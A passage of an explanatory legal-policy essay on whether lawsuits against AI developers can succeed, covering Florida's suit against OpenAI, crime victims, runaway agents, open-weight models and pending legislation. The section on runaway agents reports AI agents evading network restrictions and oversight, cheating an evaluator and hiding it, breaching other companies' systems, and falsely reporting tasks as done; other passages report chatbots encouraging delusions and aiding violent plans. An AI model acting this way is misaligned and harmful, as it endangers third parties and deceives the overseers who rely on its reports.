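| User in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions. Penalties that large are possible only if the court bases them on something close to the number of users. The New Mexico jury in the Meta case did count users, but less than a fifth as many as the state wanted. Judges can also impose much less than the maximum.

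A state can usually demand company documents during a consumer-protection investigation, before it sues and without having to survive a motion to dismiss. Smokers waited decades for that kind of access. But little in Florida's complaint against OpenAI seems to have come from such demands. The state relies heavily on a *New Yorker* article, families' lawsuits and OpenAI's publications. Some of its best inside evidence, including the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came out in Elon Musk's suit against the company.

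### What the tobacco states had and Florida doesn't

The states that sued tobacco companies could add up what they had paid to treat poor smokers. Florida says that ChatGPT has imposed "severe economic costs" but gives no figure, and one would be hard to calculate. If, for example, the state spends $500 million a year on psychiatric emergencies and ChatGPT caused 1% of them, the state's cost would be $5 million a year. At 0.1%, it would be $500,000. Nobody knows which is closer, and even the larger figure is small compared with the possible penalties. A nuisance award might still be larger, as New Mexico's against Meta was, but Florida would first have to show that ChatGPT was a significant cause of a statewide problem.

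The research behind Florida's claims is also young, whereas decades of research had linked cigarettes to cancer. Florida cites a four-week MIT study in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more. Several of Florida's other figures come from surveys about AI chatbots in general. Chat logs can identify the product in an individual case, but a statewide claim based on a survey finding that 15% of teenage users had been encouraged to take risks or harm themselves doesn't show how many of them were using ChatGPT.

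States suing AI companies also have no long period of concealment to expose. Cigarette executives spent forty years denying that their product killed anyone. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI might wipe people out. Florida uses his warnings as proof that he knew of the danger, but he made them in public, so it is hard to say that he hid it. A better answer for Florida is that a warning about human extinction doesn't alert parents to the risk that a chatbot might help a child plan a suicide.

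### When the company publishes the evidence

AI developers publish many of the kinds of findings that tobacco companies kept secret. A system card, released with a new model, describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found. Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that unsafe requests could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes." Florida argues that OpenAI has therefore known for years that its product could help people commit dangerous acts.

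This is strong evidence that the company knew of the danger, and the state got it without a subpoena. It helps most with claims of negligence and failure to warn, and with penalties for willful violations, because these depend on what the company knew or should have known. A company can hardly argue that a danger was unforeseeable after describing it in its own report.

The same report weakens any claim that OpenAI concealed the risk. Florida would reply that the legal test is whether a reasonable consumer is likely to be misled, and hardly any consumer reads a technical report. The warning on cigarette packs protected the companies because every smoker saw it. A risk described only in a system card looks more like a warning printed in a medical journal. OpenAI has a stronger defense against claims about reliability, because users see a notice on ChatGPT's screen that it can make mistakes.

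Florida's best deception claim may therefore be about testing. OpenAI has disclosed many of its models' dangers, but if it squeezed GPT-4o's testing into a week and then told the public it had tested the model properly, those disclosures would not excuse the statement. The evidence would be in emails, schedules and the accounts of people who worked there, some of whom have already described the testing as rushed.

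Companies might respond to suits like this by publishing less, but that would protect them only partly. A company that finds a danger and stays silent gives a state the concealment case that Florida lacks. Telling users about the risk plainly, where they will see it, is probably safer than publishing less or publishing as companies do now.

### Rating the state suits

| Feature | Rating | Reason |
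|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Partly | Chat logs identify ChatGPT, but the statewide surveys cover many chatbots |
| No intervening wrongdoer | Partly | True of suicide and dependence, but not of shootings |
| Few defendants, able to pay | Yes | OpenAI is one very valuable company |
| Internal documents | Partly | Testimony and a diary from Musk's suit, but few company files so far |
| Blameless victim or surrogate plaintiff | Yes | The state is suing |
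| Deception or rule-breaking | Partly | The children's data claim cites a specific rule, but no court has found a violation |
| No immunity | Yes | No statute bars the suit |

Florida's suit scores five out of seven, half a point below the private chatbot suits. States have usually done much better than individuals, so the lower score reflects how broadly Florida sued more than its chances. If Florida had sued only over children's data and safety claims, its case wouldn't involve harm caused by a criminal's actions, and it wouldn't need to show how ChatGPT had affected Floridians' mental health. That narrower case would look much like the consumer-protection case that New Mexico won against Meta.

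## Could victims of AI-assisted crime, runaway agents or wider social harm win?

Florida could drop the Florida State University shooting from its suit and still have a case against OpenAI. The people the gunman shot have to base their case on the shooting, so they must explain, as the cities that sued gun makers did, why a company should pay for somebody else's crime.

### People who never used the chatbot

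An early suit of this kind came from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate's lawyers call her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT", Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI over the same conversations. It alleges that ChatGPT told him there were computer chips in his brain and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News. Adams's case is in the California state group. Judge Seeborg allowed Soelberg's to continue in federal court, partly because the two suits allege different harms, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

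Other suits concern planned killings. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss a claim over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed there has answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In November 2026 another suit alleged that ChatGPT had written a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband and get away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

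The plaintiffs with the best evidence come from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local school, then herself. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months earlier. They allege that company leaders overruled safety staff who recommended telling the police, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, and she opened another. Sam Altman has publicly apologized for not reporting her, but the company disputes the plaintiffs' account of who made the decision.

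By September, 37 claims had been filed against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia has also sued (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*), so the campaign now has a surrogate plaintiff.

These plaintiffs are better placed than the people who sued gun makers in New York, because OpenAI allegedly knew about a particular dangerous customer. A California precedent, *Tarasoff* (1976), also requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens to attack.

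A court would have to stretch *Tarasoff* to give a chatbot company a duty to protect a whole school. It might hesitate because of the number of false alarms. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year trigger an alert about violence and five of their owners go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police to 9,995 people who would not attack anyone. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI's reviewers had read these conversations and singled out this account.

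They would also have to show that the police, once told, would have prevented an attack eight months later. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits so that plaintiffs could bring them in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says in its motion that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It would presumably blame the same institutions at trial. The location also affects damages, because Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 even for the worst injuries. The province's decision to sue in California weakens OpenAI's claim that the dispute belongs in British Columbia.

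### Who pays when the criminal can't

Victims sue companies partly because criminals are usually dead, poor or impossible to find. How much a company owes depends on how the state divides damages. Nguyen and colleagues explain joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Under this rule, a company that is 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss can owe $99,000 if the victim is 1% to blame and a penniless criminal is responsible for the rest.

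Many states have limited that rule. In California, a careless company can owe all of a family's financial losses but only its own percentage of the damages for grief. If a jury awarded $2 million for financial losses and $10 million for grief, and put 10% of the blame on OpenAI and 90% on the killer, OpenAI would owe $3 million. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, it would owe $1.2 million.

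In cyberattacks, more people act between the model and the loss. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

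A customer suing the maker of the model inside that tool would have to show that the maker was responsible despite the actions of the hackers, the people they tricked, and the Binance staff who decided what the tool could access. Binance would be a much easier target, since it held the money. But if a jury found the model's maker 2% at fault, its share would be $126 million, and under joint and several liability it could owe far more, because nobody is likely to collect from North Korea.

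### When nobody told the agent to do it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a criminal ordering it. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by experts the UN General Assembly appointed.

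Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. According to Scientific American, the disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but didn't know whose models were responsible until OpenAI (2026) published a statement on July 21. Cameron's *The five-day gap* puts the delay at five days, and Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* puts it at ten. Other companies have had similar accidents. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Anthropic says its models breached three companies' systems, and Meta says one of its models hacked another company during testing.

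Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. Tech Policy Press points out that a company that doesn't sue may still have recovered its losses privately. No court has tested this kind of claim.

A future victim of a runaway agent could have a stronger case than the victims of gun crime had, even leaving aside the gun makers' immunity law. A gun maker gives up control of a gun by selling it, and a criminal then decides to fire it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). OpenAI built the agents, ran them and could switch them off, and it could not blame a criminal for what they did.

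There are also records of what happened. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs, and OpenAI kept its own records. The logs can show each step an agent took, in more detail than federal gun tracing, which can identify the shop that sold a crime gun.

An agent's own account of what it did can be unreliable evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and permission to run commands, then had twenty researchers try to cause trouble for two weeks. Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. One had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents could also rewrite their own memory files, so courts will need logs that the agent can't alter.

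It is harder to say what wrong the company committed. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had hacked Hugging Face, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. The rule that makes employers liable for their staff applies only if a human did wrong. The federal computer-crime law requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program acts by itself. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that law against the AI company Perplexity, but in that case the agents were acting for human users.

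That leaves negligence as the most likely claim, and the main defense would be that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but that companies in later cases will not be able to. But a warning OpenAI received weakens even its own defense. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, and staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A California law also prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI did it, though OpenAI can still dispute causation or say that others share the blame.

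How people describe the incident could affect a negligence case. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the panel for treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. A jury that saw it that way might well decide that it was unforeseeable. But the criticism is a little unfair. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and a negligence plaintiff has to prove neglect of basic precautions.

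Weil would go further and make AI developers strictly liable, as the law does for people who keep wild animals, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Calo told Axios he thinks courts are unlikely to do this if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The legal scholar Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, with qualifications, as the better rule. In practice, the two rules may differ less than they seem to. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, notes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network might justify a similar inference.

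Governments may sue even if companies don't. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident over possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Florida has already cited such incidents in its motion to halt new models.

Claims get weaker when a customer is running the agent. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user, the company that set up the agent, the cloud provider and the model's maker could all blame each other, and losing a place in a fitness class is too small a harm to justify a lawsuit.

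### Altered open-weight models

An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can run it, alter it or train it to ignore its safeguards. Nobody who runs one has to keep a log. OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own machine, can read email and execute commands, and had more than 260,000 stars (a measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

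Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, a stranger strips out its safeguards and posts the new version online, and a thief uses that version to empty a hospital's bank account. The hospital may never learn which model the thief used. If it does, it still has a poor choice of defendants:

- The thief is probably out of reach.
- The stranger may be anonymous and is unlikely to have much money.
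- The website that hosted the altered model can argue that Section 230 protects it, because somebody else supplied the file.
- The original maker can say that the defect came from the stranger's changes. Makers generally aren't liable for a danger that a later, substantial alteration introduced.

The maker may also be abroad. Some of the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient link to the state where the plaintiff sues. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court wouldn't let a worker sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey, where its machine had injured him. A plaintiff who wins in an American court still has to persuade a court in the maker's country to enforce the award.

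Market-share liability wouldn't help much either, because altered models differ in how dangerous they are, as guns do.

The most promising claim would be that releasing the weights was itself careless. A company that knows users can easily remove the safeguards, and that it can't recall the model afterward, has arguably taken a foreseeable risk with other people's safety. The victim would have to identify the model, and its maker would have to be within reach of an American court. The victim would also have to overcome the argument that the criminal could have used another open model instead, and Illinois judges accepted a similar argument about gun shops.

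### Lost jobs and polluted information

People who lose work to AI usually can't sue, because competing with someone is legal. A translator whose clients switch to a chatbot is in the same position as a typist who lost work to the word processor.

Courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't follow from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property, even when a company has been careless. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local shops lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that the shops couldn't recover those losses through a negligence claim. Courts worry that if the shops could sue, their suppliers might be able to as well, and then the suppliers' employees, with no obvious place to stop. Commercial fishermen are one exception after an oil spill, but they depend directly on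 the polluted water.

A polluted information environment fits the idea of public nuisance better than lead paint does, since everyone shares it. But the First Amendment protects much false speech, and a government that sued would have to separate AI-generated falsehoods from human ones, then divide the harm among the AI companies and the people who posted the material. Climate plaintiffs must also divide the harm, but they can at least measure emissions in tons of carbon dioxide.

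Authors have shown one way around these obstacles. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a copyright suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment was for the downloading, not for income that authors may lose to AI. They could collect because copyright law gives each of them a right in a particular book, and the plaintiffs had a list of the books. Workers without a comparable right have no similar claim.

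### Rating the four kinds of harm

| Feature | Crime by a user | Runaway agent | Altered open-weight model | Harm spread over society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| No intervening wrongdoer | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few defendants, able to pay | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Internal documents | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Blameless victim or surrogate plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
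| Deception or rule-breaking | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| No immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score out of seven | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The ratings for runaway agents assume that the developer was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was, which puts their score above the 6 that cigarettes got. The score doesn't measure how much a victim could collect, and Hugging Face's disclosed losses were small. The 3.5 for harm spread over society is too high, because the seven features don't include the rule against recovering purely financial losses. Handguns got the same score, and a few gun plaintiffs did get paid.

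Victims of crimes by AI users have claims of very different strength. A family in Tumbler Ridge that can point to a flagged account and an apology from the chief executive has a much better claim than a bank whose hackers used several models and left no trace of which ones. Fraud victims may also share some of the blame. In the fake-kidnapping story that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, the husband had failed to check whether the call was real.

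### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay damages as large as the harm it caused. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a lawsuit can't cost them more than the company is worth.

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion. If the company that built it is worth $500 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its own expected cost is at most $50 million, or 5% of the total.

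| Possible loss | Expected cost to the public at 1 in 10,000 | Most the company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |

A safety measure that costs $200 million and halves the chance of the $10 trillion loss would save the public $500 million on average. It would save the company at most $25 million in damages, so a company that cared only about lawsuits wouldn't buy it. Plaintiffs might also lose. If they had a one-in-five chance of winning, the company's expected cost without the measure would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

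Companies have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including the survival of the people who run them. But the threat of damages is weakest for the largest harms, and a startup worth $100 million would reach the limit of what it could pay much sooner than OpenAI would. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil explains his proposal to address this with punitive damages. A court would charge a company extra for a small accident if the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

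### Insurance that leaves out AI

Insurance can pay victims when a company can't, as Remington's insurers did after Sandy Hook. But insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Suppose a small firm with $5 million in assets runs an agent that does $20 million of damage. With a $10 million insurance policy, the victims could collect up to $15 million. If the policy excludes AI, they could collect at most $5 million, which they would have to share with the firm's other creditors.

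Victims' own insurance coverage may be uncertain too. The law firm Vorys advises companies to check for gaps in their cyber, professional-liability and directors' policies. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) asks whether insurers will treat a break-in by an AI agent as an ordinary cyber event. If they don't, a company in Hugging Face's position could have to bear the loss or sue the developer.

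## Which laws would change the odds for AI lawsuits?

Legislatures control several of the seven features. They can bar a class of lawsuits, as Congress did for gun makers in 2005. They can also set specific rules for companies, let victims sue when a company breaks one, and make companies publish information they would otherwise keep in internal files. By early December 2026, Congress had neither shielded AI developers from lawsuits nor made them easier to sue, but a few states had passed laws that help plaintiffs.

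### Overriding state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, and the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

The order doesn't cover ordinary injury claims. A president can't repeal state law by executive order, and the text never mentions negligence or product liability. Its example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Trump also told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws alone in the bill they were drafting for Congress.

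The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, comes closer to a liability shield. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, including those that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children.

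Those two requests conflict when a user commits a crime. Negligence is a general law, and the Tumbler Ridge families are using it to seek damages from OpenAI for a shooting someone else committed. If "penalize" refers only to fines, their suits could continue, but if it includes damages, the suits would probably end. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the reach of this part unclear. Another firm, Proskauer, calls it "something like a liability shield" in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) says the plan would protect developers from lawsuits. Republicans also disagree with one another. Nelson Mullins (2026) notes that a 300-page draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, differs from the White House plan on developer liability.

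The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower. It began as a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks and narrowed the ban (Capitol Releases). They introduced the bill on July 23, and it went to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

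Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas:

- publishing information about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks;
- reporting safety incidents to governments.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The bill preserves laws that protect minors and general laws that don't target AI developers, so it wouldn't block the chatbot suits.

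The bill could still threaten injury suits because it overrides any state law, regulation, order "or other requirement." In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in the 1969 cigarette law to cover damages awards. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk is also a state requirement. The plaintiff would answer that the exception for general laws applies because every manufacturer has a duty to warn. That answer would probably succeed, but a sentence in the bill expressly preserving injury suits would settle the matter.

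This part of the bill gives immunity only to the private auditors the government would license to check the largest developers. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and would get no documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An auditor that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Victims could still sue the developer, but they would lose a second source of money in the cases where the developer is most likely to be unable to pay.

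Senate negotiators are working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block a model's release, and override state AI laws. No text had appeared by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether "state AI laws" would include injury claims. If those claims survived, the bill could help plaintiffs, since judges often treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. The negotiators had not agreed by then, and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

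A different kind of bill would protect developers that meet set requirements. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to cover mistakes that an AI makes while a doctor, lawyer or other professional is using it for a client. The developer would be immune from ordinary tort claims if it published a summary of the model's abilities and limits and the instructions that govern its behavior, and kept both up to date. Reckless developers would get no protection. The professional would still be liable, and the bill wouldn't cover someone who asked ChatGPT for medical advice directly, as the Florida pastor did. Congress hasn't passed it.

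The table applies these measures to three of the AI harms already in dispute.

| Would it block a suit over... | a suicide after chatbot use? | a shooting planned with a chatbot? | a break-in by a company's own agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | No | No |
| White House request | Probably not | Yes, if "penalize" includes damages | Possibly, if a verdict over careless testing counts as regulating development |
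| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Only a suit against a licensed auditor, and only after a catastrophe |
| RISE Act | No | No | No |

### Making AI companies easier to sue

Families suing OpenAI still have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning.

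Two less noticed parts of the bill would also help plaintiffs. Developers could not use contracts to make users waive their rights, which would weaken OpenAI's argument based on its terms of use. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, so a company like Moonshot would be easier to sue. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Congress hasn't passed this bill either. The European Union has gone further, with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

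California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets people injured by a violation sue companies that run companion chatbots. The companies must have a procedure for preventing conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Plaintiffs who win can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees.

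The lawyers' fees may matter more than the $1,000 minimum payment. Cost ended the Cipollone case, and a good but small claim becomes worth taking if the loser must pay the winner's lawyers. If 100,000 teenagers sued together and each proved one violation and an injury from it, they could collect $100 million in minimum payments. But they would have to prove each injury individually, and the children's case against McDonald's failed over that kind of individual proof.

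SB 243 also gives a family a specific rule to point to, so the jury doesn't have to decide from scratch what a careful chatbot company would do. It came too late for the Raines, whose son died in April 2025. Mathias Habib's conversations took place after the law took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, and OpenAI could dispute whether it protects users abroad. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT isn't a companion chatbot. The law's definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which favors the families, but excludes bots used only for jobs such as customer service.

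New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, imposes similar duties but leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a grieving family can't sue under it. The family can still cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Records a court can use

California's other new law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the online guide *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and penalties reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has comparable duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The Future of Privacy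 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature has also passed a frontier safety bill.

Victims can't sue under the California or New York law, but they can use the documents those laws require as evidence. If a company publishes a safety procedure and then skips it, a jury can see the company's own description of what it should have done. An incident report shows that the company knew about a danger by a certain date, which would give the next victim of a runaway agent a good answer to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a specific rule that California's attorney general can enforce.

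The records are of limited use to plaintiffs. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a plaintiff would normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before requesting them in discovery. Both laws concern disasters, and a company's plan for preventing a biological attack is weak evidence of how its chatbot treats a depressed teenager. A developer that followed its published procedure can also offer that as evidence of care.

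Plaintiffs would probably keep access to most of these records under the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the Act would replace. In their place, the Act would create federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and release an edited version of a yearly audit, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could enforce these duties, but Congress would set them for every state, so no state could later require stricter reporting.

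The case for disclosure draws partly on tobacco. In 2024, after vetoing an AI safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on particular bills. It examined earlier industries, including tobacco, and concluded that lawmakers should use companies' expertise but have outsiders verify the companies' safety claims. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and independent testers from retaliation or lawsuits, and collecting reports of harm after a product's release.

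Tobacco lawsuits forced out information that regulators later used, whereas AI regulation would force out information that plaintiffs could then use. But cigarette makers' scientists knew that their product caused cancer, while an AI developer may not know what its model will do. A reporting rule can't reveal a danger that nobody has looked for, so outside testing is at least as important as disclosure.

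### Does injury law need changing?

In a 2024 RAND report on existing American injury law, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that a developer could already face substantial liability if it neglected the industry's leading safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous uses, building in safeguards and protecting its weights from theft. They found that this could include liability for harm done by a third party who misused or stole the model, but stressed that the outcome is uncertain and varies by state. The published safety frameworks would make such claims easier because they show what the leading practices are.

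Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that general rules on injury, contract and crime are already adequate for AI. He writes that legislators can't predict a fast-moving technology and that the largest companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The second argument also counts against laws that shield developers from liability, since a powerful industry would ask for that kind of special rule. Dickinson's case for general law is more convincing for a defective medication schedule than for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

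Weil starts from that disaster. He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, because a negligence trial examines only the precautions that a plaintiff can identify and a jury can judge. A jury can decide whether a company should have run another week of tests, but it can hardly decide whether the company should have spent twice as much on basic safety research or not built the model at all. A company that pays for every injury has a reason to consider those questions itself. The objection is that it would pay for all the harm its models do while collecting only part of the benefit, so it might hold back useful products.

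Weil would have courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for losses too large for the company to pay. In the earlier example, a $500 billion company running a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $10 trillion disaster would avoid paying $950 million of the expected cost. If the same conduct has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit, the court would have to add $95 billion to the award to make the company bear the full expected cost.

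The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the extra award would be $950 million. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so punitive damages for a $10 million accident would normally be limited to about $90 million, roughly a thousandth of the $95 billion. Weil's reasoning about incentives is sound, but a court couldn't apply it at this scale without a major change in constitutional law. A statute that required a fee or insurance before any accident would avoid this limit, though someone would still have to estimate the risk.

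Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI during the transition to much more capable systems. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Consumer-protection and civil-rights claims would be allowed, so Florida could still sue over what OpenAI told parents.

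The slowness of lawsuits is a good reason to want an alternative. Ball estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, while the first trial over GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is unlikely before 2027. Certifiers could also examine a company's practices before anyone was hurt. But a family whose relative was killed by a certified company's customer would lose the right to compensation, along with the discovery process that might reveal what the certifier had missed. Certifiers competing for developers' business would also be tempted to go easy on them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the people with the strongest motive to find a certifier's mistakes would no longer have a case.

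The meaning of "misuse" would also be a problem. OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use by discussing self-harm, and a certified company could make the same argument to claim protection in a suicide case. The scheme also fits open-weight models badly. Ball acknowledges that their developers often can't monitor how people use them or stop them from removing the safeguards, and says the solution is unclear.

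Ball's bargain also depends on developers fearing lawsuits enough to accept oversight in exchange for protection. If Congress gave them the White House's version of that protection, which doesn't require certification, they would have little reason to accept oversight.
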